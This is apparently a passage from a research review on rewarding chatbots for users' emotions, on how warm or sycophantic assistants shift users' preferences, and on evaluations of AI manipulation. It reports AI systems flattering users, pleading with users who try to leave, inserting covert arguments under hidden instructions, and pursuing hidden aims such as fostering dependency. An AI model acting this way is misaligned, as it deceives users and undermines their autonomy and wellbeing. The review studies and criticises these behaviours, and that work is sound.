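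Companies use more elaborate training than this, and messages that combine sadness with a factual question may be rare. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm does the same harm. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Until someone shows that this works, a developer who trains a model to earn heart reactions has reason to test its accuracy separately, especially with users who sound unhappy.

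### Rewarding a simulated feeling

A heart or a thumbs-up is only a proxy for how someone feels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used the feeling itself as the reward, though it was a simulated one. The Tencent researchers had a language model play users with a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user works out how it would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes its next message. The conversation ends when the emotional goal is met, after ten turns at most, or early if the score falls to zero. The reward is:

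r = final emotion score / 100

A conversation that ends at 80 therefore earns 0.8, whatever happened earlier. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and its average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model became slightly worse at mathematics and no worse at programming. But one model played the users in both training and the test, so some of the gain may be specific to how that model responds.

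Researchers at Nanjing University and Alibaba gave credit for each reply as well as for the outcome. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, have a simulated user track two numbers from 0 to 100: how upset the user is, *a*, and how willing they are to trust or engage with the model, *t*. The credit for one reply depends on the change (Δ) in each:

credit = ½ × (−Δa / 100) + ½ × (Δt / 100)

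If a reply lowers *a* from 80 to 60 and raises *t* from 20 to 30, it earns a credit of ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.15. During training, the researchers subtract the conversation's average credit from each reply's credit. The adjusted credits add up to zero, so they only show which replies did better or worse than the rest.

A separate score measures how well the whole conversation went. On each of two measures, the starting point counts as 0, a realistic good result as +1, and a breakdown as −1, and the final score is the average of the two. If *a* starts at 80 and a good result is 30, ending at 55 scores +0.5. Each measure is capped at +1, so once a frustrated user is as calm as the scenario realistically allows, the score doesn't rise further if the model makes them happier or more attached. By contrast, the first study's reward keeps rising until the user reaches 100.

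With this method, the average score of Qwen3-8B rose from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale from −100 to +100. When training did not assign credit to individual replies, the score reached only −4.9. The trained version scored +16.6 when an unfamiliar model played the users, so part of what it learned carried over. The researchers also collected more than 4,000 human comparisons of 15 existing models. The ranking from these comparisons broadly agreed with the main simulator's (a correlation of 0.82), which is some evidence that the simulator's judgements resemble people's.

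### What the score leaves out

Neither formula has a separate term for whether the user's problem was solved. Someone who has lost a job could finish one conversation with a score of 90 and no plan, and another with a score of 60 and a useful plan, and the first would get a higher reward. The scores also don't measure whether the comforting replies were true or how the user would feel the next day.

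In the Tencent study, the trained models used much more praise and empathy, while advice and analysis of the problem remained rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and some evidence supports them. In the best version, advice went from making the simulated user feel worse to making them feel better, which suggests the model had learned when to offer it. Another language model also rated the trained versions' suggestions as better. Many people who talk about a painful event want someone to listen, so giving little advice isn't necessarily a fault.

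The omission matters more when a good reply has to disappoint someone. One group of scenarios in *EIBench* requires the model to keep a limit while the user pushes against it. All 15 existing models scored below zero on these, meaning the simulated user felt worse at the end than at the start, and the trained Qwen3-8B reached only +0.2. The formula has no separate term for whether the model kept the limit, so in principle the model could score higher by giving way.

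Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, measured both mood and success. Their assistant helps people with tasks such as finding and booking places, so software can check whether it met the user's request. A simulated user's emotion after each reply counts as +1, 0 or −1. The researchers trained versions of the same Llama model with different rewards:

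| Reward | Tasks completed | Average mood |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of human examples only) | 54.7% | 0.342 |
| Mood only | 49.0% | 0.404 |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 |

Training on mood alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. The model also made more errors in the information it gave. But with a second model, the mood reward raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%, so rewarding mood doesn't always reduce task success.

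### The case for emotion rewards

The same experiment contains the best argument for rewarding emotion. Both models completed the most tasks when trained with the emotion and task rewards together, though only slightly more than with the task reward alone. Frustration is often a sign that an assistant has misunderstood something, so a model that learns to avoid causing it may learn to check what the user meant. When paid participants tried the Llama versions, the one trained with both rewards asked clarifying questions in 73% of conversations, compared with 53% for a version trained with neither. Participants also reported slightly more success and a better mood with the version trained on both. Because the other version lacked the task reward too, these differences can't be attributed to the emotion reward alone.

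Ignoring feelings has drawbacks too. Before training, three quarters of the Tencent model's conversations with distressed simulated users ended with the user feeling terrible. Someone who has just lost a loved one may need comfort before practical help, and a reward based only on solving problems could teach a model to skip the comfort.

These results favour using emotion as one reward among several, including one for whether users got what they came for. The developer of a booking assistant can check whether a user got the right booking by looking in a database. There is no equally simple check when someone asks whether to leave a marriage, so a developer of emotional support software would find it much harder to correct for what the emotion score leaves out.

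## What happens to the feelings and preferences of people who use such assistants?

Talking to a warm or agreeable chatbot tends to make people feel a little better immediately afterwards. In trials lasting three or four weeks, warmth and flattery did not measurably improve wellbeing, but people became somewhat more inclined to take personal matters to an AI. No trial has yet shown that this inclination lasts after the conversations end.

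Here, a changed preference means that someone ranks talking to an AI against talking to a person differently than before. Researchers mostly measure this by asking people whom they would choose for a personal conversation, so the evidence concerns stated preferences. Some ask how much people intend to seek AI companionship in future, which is a looser measure because someone can want more company from both AIs and people. Feeling sad when a chatbot goes away, or staying in a chat for three more messages, doesn't count as a changed preference.

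### Four weeks with a friendlier model

The largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), altered the chatbot's personality directly with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the model's own to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. Here the trait was relationship-seeking, which covers humour, displays of emotion, claims to have lived experience, and signs of investment in the user. The researchers produced five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1), with the unaltered model at 0.

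They assigned 2,028 British adults at random to one version each. Participants chatted with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Chance also decided whether they talked about personal matters or British policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats, which made little difference. The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking model with people who had a relationship-avoiding one, in points on 100-point scales:

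| Measure | Average difference | Change in the difference over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Shrank |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Steady |
| Pleasantness of mood after a chat | +2.5 | Shrank |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

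In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because users had come to find the cold models more engaging. A company that chose between the two after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much people would keep liking the friendlier one.

Kirk and colleagues compare participants' growing sadness and declining liking to the split between "wanting" and liking in addiction. The parallel is loose because their measure of wanting is how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended, and people can be sad that something is over without craving it. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. In 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency.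 They estimate that relationship-seeking models produce one more such case for every 23 users than relationship-avoiding models do. But the method sorts every participant into one of four groups by whether liking and sadness rose or fell, so these figures include people whose feelings barely changed.

The 5.8-point rise in intention to seek AI companionship is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). However, the comparison leaves out the unaltered model, so part of the difference could come from cold models discouraging people. Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised the same intention by 7.5 points, so the subject of conversation mattered at least as much as the personality.

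Engagement, attachment and intention all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, about +0.5, and were lower at +1. The researchers placed 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored +0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to that peak.

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on scores from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about policy helped a little and talking about personal matters had no effect. This explanation is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned to the single-conversation and month-long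 groups.

### A month of ChatGPT

A 28-day trial with OpenAI examined the choice between AI and human company more directly. Two papers and an essay described below all draw on this trial, so their findings are not independent. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), the first paper, by Fang and colleagues (2025), found that the topic of conversation and the use of text or voice both influenced emotional dependence, and that people who trusted the chatbot or felt drawn to it at the outset became more dependent. The second, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), reports the results on preferences, which come from 981 people. The essay, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), uses those results to argue for regulation.

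Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Chance decided whether they discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the month, they said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, in a separate question, whether they would choose a human:

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
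| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations raised the share of people who would choose an AI by about 13 percentage points and lowered the share who would choose a human by about 9, relative to the non-personal group. The groups started at different levels, but the difference remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for that. In the open group, preference for humans did not fall significantly more than in the non-personal group.

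This result is the clearest evidence that using an assistant can change what people say they want, since the non-personal group used the same chatbot for just as long. Almost three quarters of the personal group still said they would choose a human. The evidence has two main weaknesses. The analysis includes only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled participants who kept up the chats and completed the surveys, and they may be people who take to chatbots easily. Also, nobody checked whom participants went on to confide in.

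### Five minutes with a machine or a stranger

Shi and colleagues also tested whether a single conversation could change people's preferences, even if they hadn't wanted to talk to an AI. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of the answer. They instructed both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic. After five minutes of text chat, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared both among people who had asked for a human and among those who had asked for an AI.

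The 25-point gap overstates how much using the AI made people prefer it, though. By the paper's counts of the 944 people in this analysis, 68% of those assigned to the AI had asked for one beforehand, so the share choosing AI rose by only about two points. Among those assigned to a person, it fell from 62% to 45.5%. The two questions differed slightly, because the first was about the experience participants were about to describe and the second was about a future one. Even so, most of the gap seems to come from people who came to prefer human company after trying it. A likely reason is that strangers were much less judgmental than participants had expected.

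People who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 0.9 standard deviations higher than they had predicted. Some of the change in their preferences may therefore be ordinary learning, as when a shopper switches toothpaste after reading about fluoride. But they learned only how five minutes with an AI feels, which helps them predict another short conversation but is poor evidence about the effects of confiding in an AI for years.

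The AI got better ratings than the human listeners mainly from people who had asked for an AI. But when a language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, the scores did not differ between people who had asked for an AI and people who hadn't. Studies that let everyone pick their partner therefore tend to overstate how much an average person would benefit from talking to an AI.

### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

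An agreeable chatbot might also change how people feel about the people already in their lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. All three AIs were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about personal situations, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which uncritical support could do damage.

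Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral AI. The effect was small (0.20 standard deviations), and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The time people spent with others didn't change. Their inclination to seek advice from the AI moved 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to their inclination to ask friends and family.

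Ibrahim and colleagues think that people compare the AI's company with that of other people. Users of the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was 0.13. The smaller this gap, the less satisfied people were with human contact. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers assigned the AIs at random but not the size of the gap. A separate experiment with 592 people offers some support. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take 0.18 standard deviations more effort.

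The trial tested whether particular groups, such as people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, accounted for its main effects, and found no such group. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, a trained model singled out vulnerable users. In the trial, the sycophancy came from a fixed instruction that applied to everyone.

When another 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Each trial conversation lasted only three turns, and results from Kirk and colleagues suggest that such early choices overstate how much people will like a warm model later.

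### How long the changes last

In the experiments with strangers, people stated their new preference within minutes. Both month-long trials measured preferences at the end of the month, and the sycophancy trial measured them weekly while the conversations continued. The longest-lasting preference change shown in a trial was therefore still present after 28 days of daily use. A single conversation seems to have little lasting effect. In the separate group that Kirk and colleagues followed, neither the model's personality nor the topic significantly affected intentions a month later.

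Shi and colleagues argue that the changes will build up. Each good experience makes another conversation with an AI more likely, and that conversation strengthens the habit, a process they call path dependence. The argument is plausible, but their trial measured preferences only twice, so it can't show whether the change was speeding up or levelling off. In the sycophancy trial, the shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then held steady for three weeks. In the steering-vector trial, however, people who discussed personal matters relied on the model increasingly. They scored 7 points higher than the policy group on that measure in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth.

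To find out whether a preference lasts, researchers would have to end the conversations and ask the same people again some months later. If the preference had gone, the change would be closer to that in the feed's user, whose restlessness may have changed what they wanted only while it lasted.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

AI companions are chatbots that companies sell mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They sent each app 200 goodbyes, using GPT-4o to play the user. It made small talk for four messages, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now".

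Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The audit shows how the apps respond to a new user, but not how often real users get such replies or how a companion responds after a year of use.

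The researchers then tested five of the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one from the audit. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Extra messages in the experiment | Extra seconds |
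|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 |
| Saying that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.9 | 42 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.6 | 98 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 13% | 1.6 | 63 |

The audit also found a few replies that simply ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiment left out.

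The tactics raised engagement, but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people kept talking. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, a promise to say "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic, though not the extra time. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself because they rely on feelings that people reported after the chat. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of people answered politely. One participant, whom the chatbot had pretended to grab by the arm, offered to talk again that evening.

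Another 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 when the app pretended to restrain the user, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hint. The hint, which had kept people longest, made them no more likely than a neutral reply to say they would leave, so a company that relied on complaints would have no reason to remove it.

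These results show that the chatbot influenced people's behaviour for a minute or two. The participants were paid volunteers who were new to the chatbot, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone came to prefer its company. In a repeat with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

### Companion users a year later

Observational studies follow real users for longer, but they can't separate the effects of a chatbot from the reasons people use it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the time of the first survey were more likely to use them for companionship a year later. Continued use was associated with lower wellbeing, and seeing other people less statistically accounted for most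 of this association.

The links are weak. People whose initial use was one standard deviation more intensive scored about 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing a year later, through continued use. The researchers adjusted for initial wellbeing, which rules out the simplest explanation, that unhappy people chose the app to begin with. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey. Someone whose friends had moved away in the meantime might be lonelier and use the chatbot more as a result, and the figures would look the same. Almost two thirds of the original sample had also dropped out.

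Interviews suggest that chatbots can both help users and make them dependent. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, some of whom kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. They said the chatbots helped them, partly by listening at any hour without judging them. They also described growing dependent and continuing to use the chatbots even though it worried them. Several had turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford therapy or had nobody to talk to, and one said they would have preferred a person.

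### Delusions, romance and long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them. All 19 showed signs of delusional thinking, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Some users confided violent thoughts, and the chatbot responded with encouragement about one time in three.

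Romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. This correlation doesn't show that companies trained the chatbots to use romance to keep people talking. Some of it could arise because longer conversations have more chances to include such messages. If each message had a 1% chance of being romantic, about 10% of 10-message conversations would contain a romantic message, compared with about 87% of 200-message conversations. Moore and colleagues also found that romantic messages tended to come before long stretches of further talk, which the number of messages explains less well. But a user who is falling in love will both invite romantic replies and keep talking for hours. The researchers leave open whether such messages cause long conversations or result from them.

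Even if romantic messages make people stay, that wouldn't show that anyone had optimised for longer conversations. A model can also produce such messages because its training data contains romantic stories or because a user asks for role play. Evidence of optimisation would need to show that training or product tests favoured these messages *because* they made conversations longer. Examples include the reward used in training, or a comparison with a model trained without that reward.

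The farewell audit is good evidence that the apps put pressure on users, but only weak evidence about why. Chai's makers had published a method for selecting replies that lengthen conversations, yet their app had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. The most common tactic across the apps, complaining that the user was leaving early, was also one of the weakest in the experiment. If the companies had tuned their goodbyes to keep users talking longer, they would probably have used more hints and fewer of these complaints.

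### Therapy chatbots and doubts about addiction

Some chatbots seem to help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a generative chatbot for American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which users' symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard. It also describes structured mental health programmes that reduced anxiety.

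A waiting list is a weak comparison because the people on it get nothing. The trial shows that this chatbot was better than waiting, but not whether it was better than a self-help book or as good as a therapist. For many people, though, waiting is the realistic alternative. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average delay of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States. They also point out that company employees with a financial stake ran several of the early studies of therapy chatbots. Results for a purpose-built programme don't apply to a general assistant. In the steering-vector trial, a month of personal conversations with a general model brought no gain in emotional health over a single conversation.

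Whether companions are addictive is uncertain. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

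This result counts against treating every regular user as an addict, but it is weak evidence that companions are harmless, because a trial of 183 people would probably miss an effect as small as the 0.2 standard deviations in the sycophancy trial. De Freitas and colleagues note that some users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role play. That doesn't prove addiction, but it is a strong reaction to a change that a company can make overnight.

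Trials this short and small also can't measure rare harm. If a month of use caused delusions in one in a thousand people, a trial of 2,000 people would have about a 14% chance of including no cases. One or two cases would be hard to tell from illness that would have appeared anyway.

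## Which criteria hold up when applied to AI assistants?

Most people would excuse the first two of these behaviours and object, some more than others, to the rest:

- A woman whose father has just died asks how to cancel his phone contract, and the assistant answers in a gentler tone than usual.
- A man asks an assistant to keep him running three times a week, and it praises and prods him.
- An assistant that learned from users' ratings calls a weak business plan brilliant.
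- A companion tells a user who is logging off that it will be lonely.
- A woman who has lost her job and can't pay Friday's rent ends a conversation feeling cheerful, but with no plan for the rent.
- An assistant follows a hidden instruction to slip arguments for a policy into conversations about other things.

In the table, "yes" is a reason for suspicion, and a question mark means that a reasonable person could give the opposite answer.

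| Criterion | Gentle tone | Requested coach | Learned flattery | Pleading goodbye | Cheering up only | Hidden argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | No? | No? | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | No? | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No? |
| Covertness | Yes? | No | Yes | No? | Yes? | Yes |
| Reasoning | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |
| Fit | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No |
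| Carelessness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Vulnerability | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? |
| Harm | No | No | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Unknown |
| Endorsement | No | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes |

Only the reasoning and endorsement criteria rule out manipulation in the first two behaviours and point towards it in the other four. This supports the two criteria less than it seems to, because they are also the closest to moral judgments. Someone who already thinks flattery is wrong will readily agree that it distorts reasoning. The incentive criterion is less interesting, but company records can show whether a system has an incentive to flatter.

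### The disputed answers

The gentle reply appears to meet three criteria for manipulation. The bereaved woman probably doesn't notice the change of tone, it comforts her because she is grieving, and soft wording gives her no reason to feel anything. It is easy to deny that the reply meets the first two. The assistant could mention its tone without spoiling the effect, so the influence is hardly covert, and it responds to her grief without using it to get anything from her. The third, carelessness, is harder to deny, though Klenk could accept that result, since he thinks manipulation can be permissible. Still, carelessness is a poor first filter because it counts against an ordinary kindness.

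The "no" answers in that column hold only if the gentler tone doesn't change the content. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more mistakes, especially with users who said they were sad. If the gentler assistant also gets the cancellation terms wrong, the answer on harm becomes yes.

The man with the coach asked for help with his weak will, so intent and vulnerability are poor signs of manipulation in his case. But he asked for encouragement, and that request doesn't cover shame, even if shame would get him out of the door more reliably. Incentive also becomes a sign of manipulation if the coach maximises app openings instead of aiming for three runs a week.

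Users can see the companion's plea but may not see its purpose. Incentive and intent are unknown, because a companion can plead without anyone having trained it to prolong conversations. Fit is easier to judge, since guilt would fit only if leaving hurt the companion. If its makers don't believe that it does, then by their own account the plea fails this criterion.

Cheering up the woman who owes rent is the hardest case. Feeling better may help her call the landlord or lead her not to. A fair test compares cheering her up with comforting her and then asking about Friday. If she only wanted someone to listen, most of the answers in that column change from yes to no, so the same messages can be innocent for one user and harmful for another.

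The hidden argument does not meet the intent criterion, because an assistant following a fixed instruction would insert the same sentences even if they convinced nobody. The intention belongs to whoever wrote the instruction. The argument itself may be sound, but the user misjudges how much weight to give it because they take it for a neutral aside.

### Hidden and open argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covertness directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). The chatbot was to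 raise the subject only where it fitted, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Everyone else used the unmodified chatbot, and 632 of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The researchers treated support for payments of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved that vote by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

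The hidden group also received less argument than the open group, so the gap between them doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it fail. Four in ten people in the hidden group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create openings. When it came up, the sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, though. Adjusting for it raised the estimate to just 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded.

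An earlier test on the same platform comes closer to separating the effect of secrecy from that of quantity. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had an undisclosed instruction to present it favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An undisclosed slant can evidently shift opinions when the whole conversation is about the subject. The topic and the comparison group were different, so the difference between the two results does not isolate the effect of secrecy.

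Users in the hidden group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that persuades users covertly risks losing customers. But another of their results suggests training chatbots on people's approval could favour covert persuasion. They generated openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that had received hidden arguments, then scored both sets of replies with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The reply with hidden arguments scored higher in 67% of pairs.

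Open argument is powerful partly because an AI can supply so much of it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, which they attribute to how quickly it supplied information. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

Someone who receives dozens of claims in ten minutes can inspect very few of them. This somewhat weakens the usual defence of open persuasion, made by Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Covertness is therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant changes people's minds, and openness doesn't guarantee that they had a real chance to weigh the argument. Covert persuasion is still a wrong, because a user who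 learns that an assistant was arguing under secret instructions has a complaint even if their opinion never changed.

### When users learn the strategy

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied what happens when people learn afterwards that a chatbot was following an undisclosed strategy. For about a month, 22 adults chatted with a companion chatbot called Day. Without telling them, Day either stayed on a subject and explored it in more depth, or acted "bored" and changed the subject. Before each chat, another model wrote a profile of the participant and goals for the conversation. In one set of notes, that model described a user as feeling guilty about accepting kindness and advised Day to challenge this gently.

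The researchers revealed all this in stages. Participants first reread their own chats, then read extracts from other people's, and finally saw Day's strategy and its notes on them. All 22 came to see their earlier conversations differently, but they disagreed about whether it mattered. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Another said nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. A third would rather not have known, because he would keep looking for hooks.

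Some participants had explained Day's behaviour wrongly. One believed Day had learned not to pry, when it was following a strategy of not prying with anyone. Still, 16 of the 22 credited Day with adapting to them, and 12 wanted controls, such as a way to stop it digging on days when they were tired. The group was small and mostly young, and the interviews took place after the chats had ended. They show how people reinterpret a strategy, but not whether knowing about it during the chats would have changed their behaviour.

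*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measured the effect of disclosure during a conversation. In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. About half saw a warning after the third reply, along with labels that named each tactic and the aim it might serve. People's beliefs moved 3.3 points toward the agent's aim on a 100-point scale with the labels, compared with 15.3 points without them.

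That is a large reduction, but while people who saw the labels thought much worse of the agent, their plans to act on its advice changed less. And because every participant talked to a manipulative agent, the experiment can't show whether the labels made people more discerning or just more suspicious, even of good advice.

The labels also drew on unusually good information, because the software took them from the agent's own plan for each reply. When two human readers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched either reader's. A user of a commercial assistant couldn't get comparable labels without the company's help.

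Disclosing an attempt to influence someone can remove its effect, the wrong in it, both or neither, depending on the behaviour. If a company announces that its assistant will argue for basic income, the secrecy ends, and the labelling experiment suggests that much of the effect would too. The runner already knows what his coach is doing and runs anyway, so the effect survives, and there was no wrong to remove. A warning about flattery might stop someone believing that their business plan is brilliant, but they still wouldn't know what was wrong with it. Disclosure may change neither the effect nor the wrong in the case of the pleading companion, because people can feel awkward about leaving even when they know it is software. Neither study tested flattery or goodbyes, so the last two answers are guesses.

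### What manipulation tests measure

Google DeepMind's evaluation counts manipulative attempts separately from their success. Akbulut and colleagues told one version of Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics. They gave another only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive people. In conversations about public policy, tactics such as appeals to guilt and false urgency appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions were often equally effective at changing people's beliefs or behavior, such as whether they signed a petition. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change.

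The count of tactics is relevant to the reasoning criterion, and the outcomes are loosely relevant to the harm criterion. We can learn little about incentives from the evaluation, because the researchers gave the model its goal. A model that had learned from users' ratings to flatter them could do well on it, since flattery isn't one of the eight tactics it counts. The evaluation also didn't cover companionship, where chatbots sometimes plead with users who say goodbye.

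The PUPPET project gives more weight to the hidden aim. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) classify an influence by how hidden it is, which weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets the individual, and separately judge whether its aim is good or bad for the user. In their experiment, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a relevant belief before and after. GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations and a benign one in others. For a user who felt lonely, for instance, the harmful aim was to make them more dependent on the AI.

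Shen and colleagues then checked whether existing manipulation detectors could pick out the conversations that had changed people's beliefs most. Scores from nearly all the detectors were unrelated to the size of the change, and the highest correlation was only 0.14. Asking GPT-4o to predict each person's new belief worked better, with a correlation of 0.46 between the predicted and actual changes. Detecting manipulative language therefore can't replace measuring the effect of conversations on people. PUPPET covers covertness, vulnerability and the moral quality of the aim, but not endorsement after reflection, because participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation.

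*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users instead of real ones so that it could cover more ground. It ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios with GPT-4o playing the user. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation for 15 strategies, including flattery, encouraging dependency and emotional blackmail. The scorer also read the reasoning that the tested model wrote before each reply, which gives some evidence of intent. Flattery was among the most common strategies, but emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency were most strongly associated with the simulated user giving way. Because GPT-4o both played the user and scored the conversations, this association may partly reflect how GPT-4o simulates and scores responses to manipulation, rather than how people respond.

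In their most useful experiment, the researchers changed the model's goal. DeepSeek-V3.2's dependency score rose by 0.70 on a ten-point scale when they told it to pursue outcomes such as prolonging the conversation or increasing dependence, and fell by 1.41 when they told it to respect the user's autonomy. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted. Because an objective can change how much one model manipulates while barely affecting another, an auditor has to examine the goal and the behaviour together.

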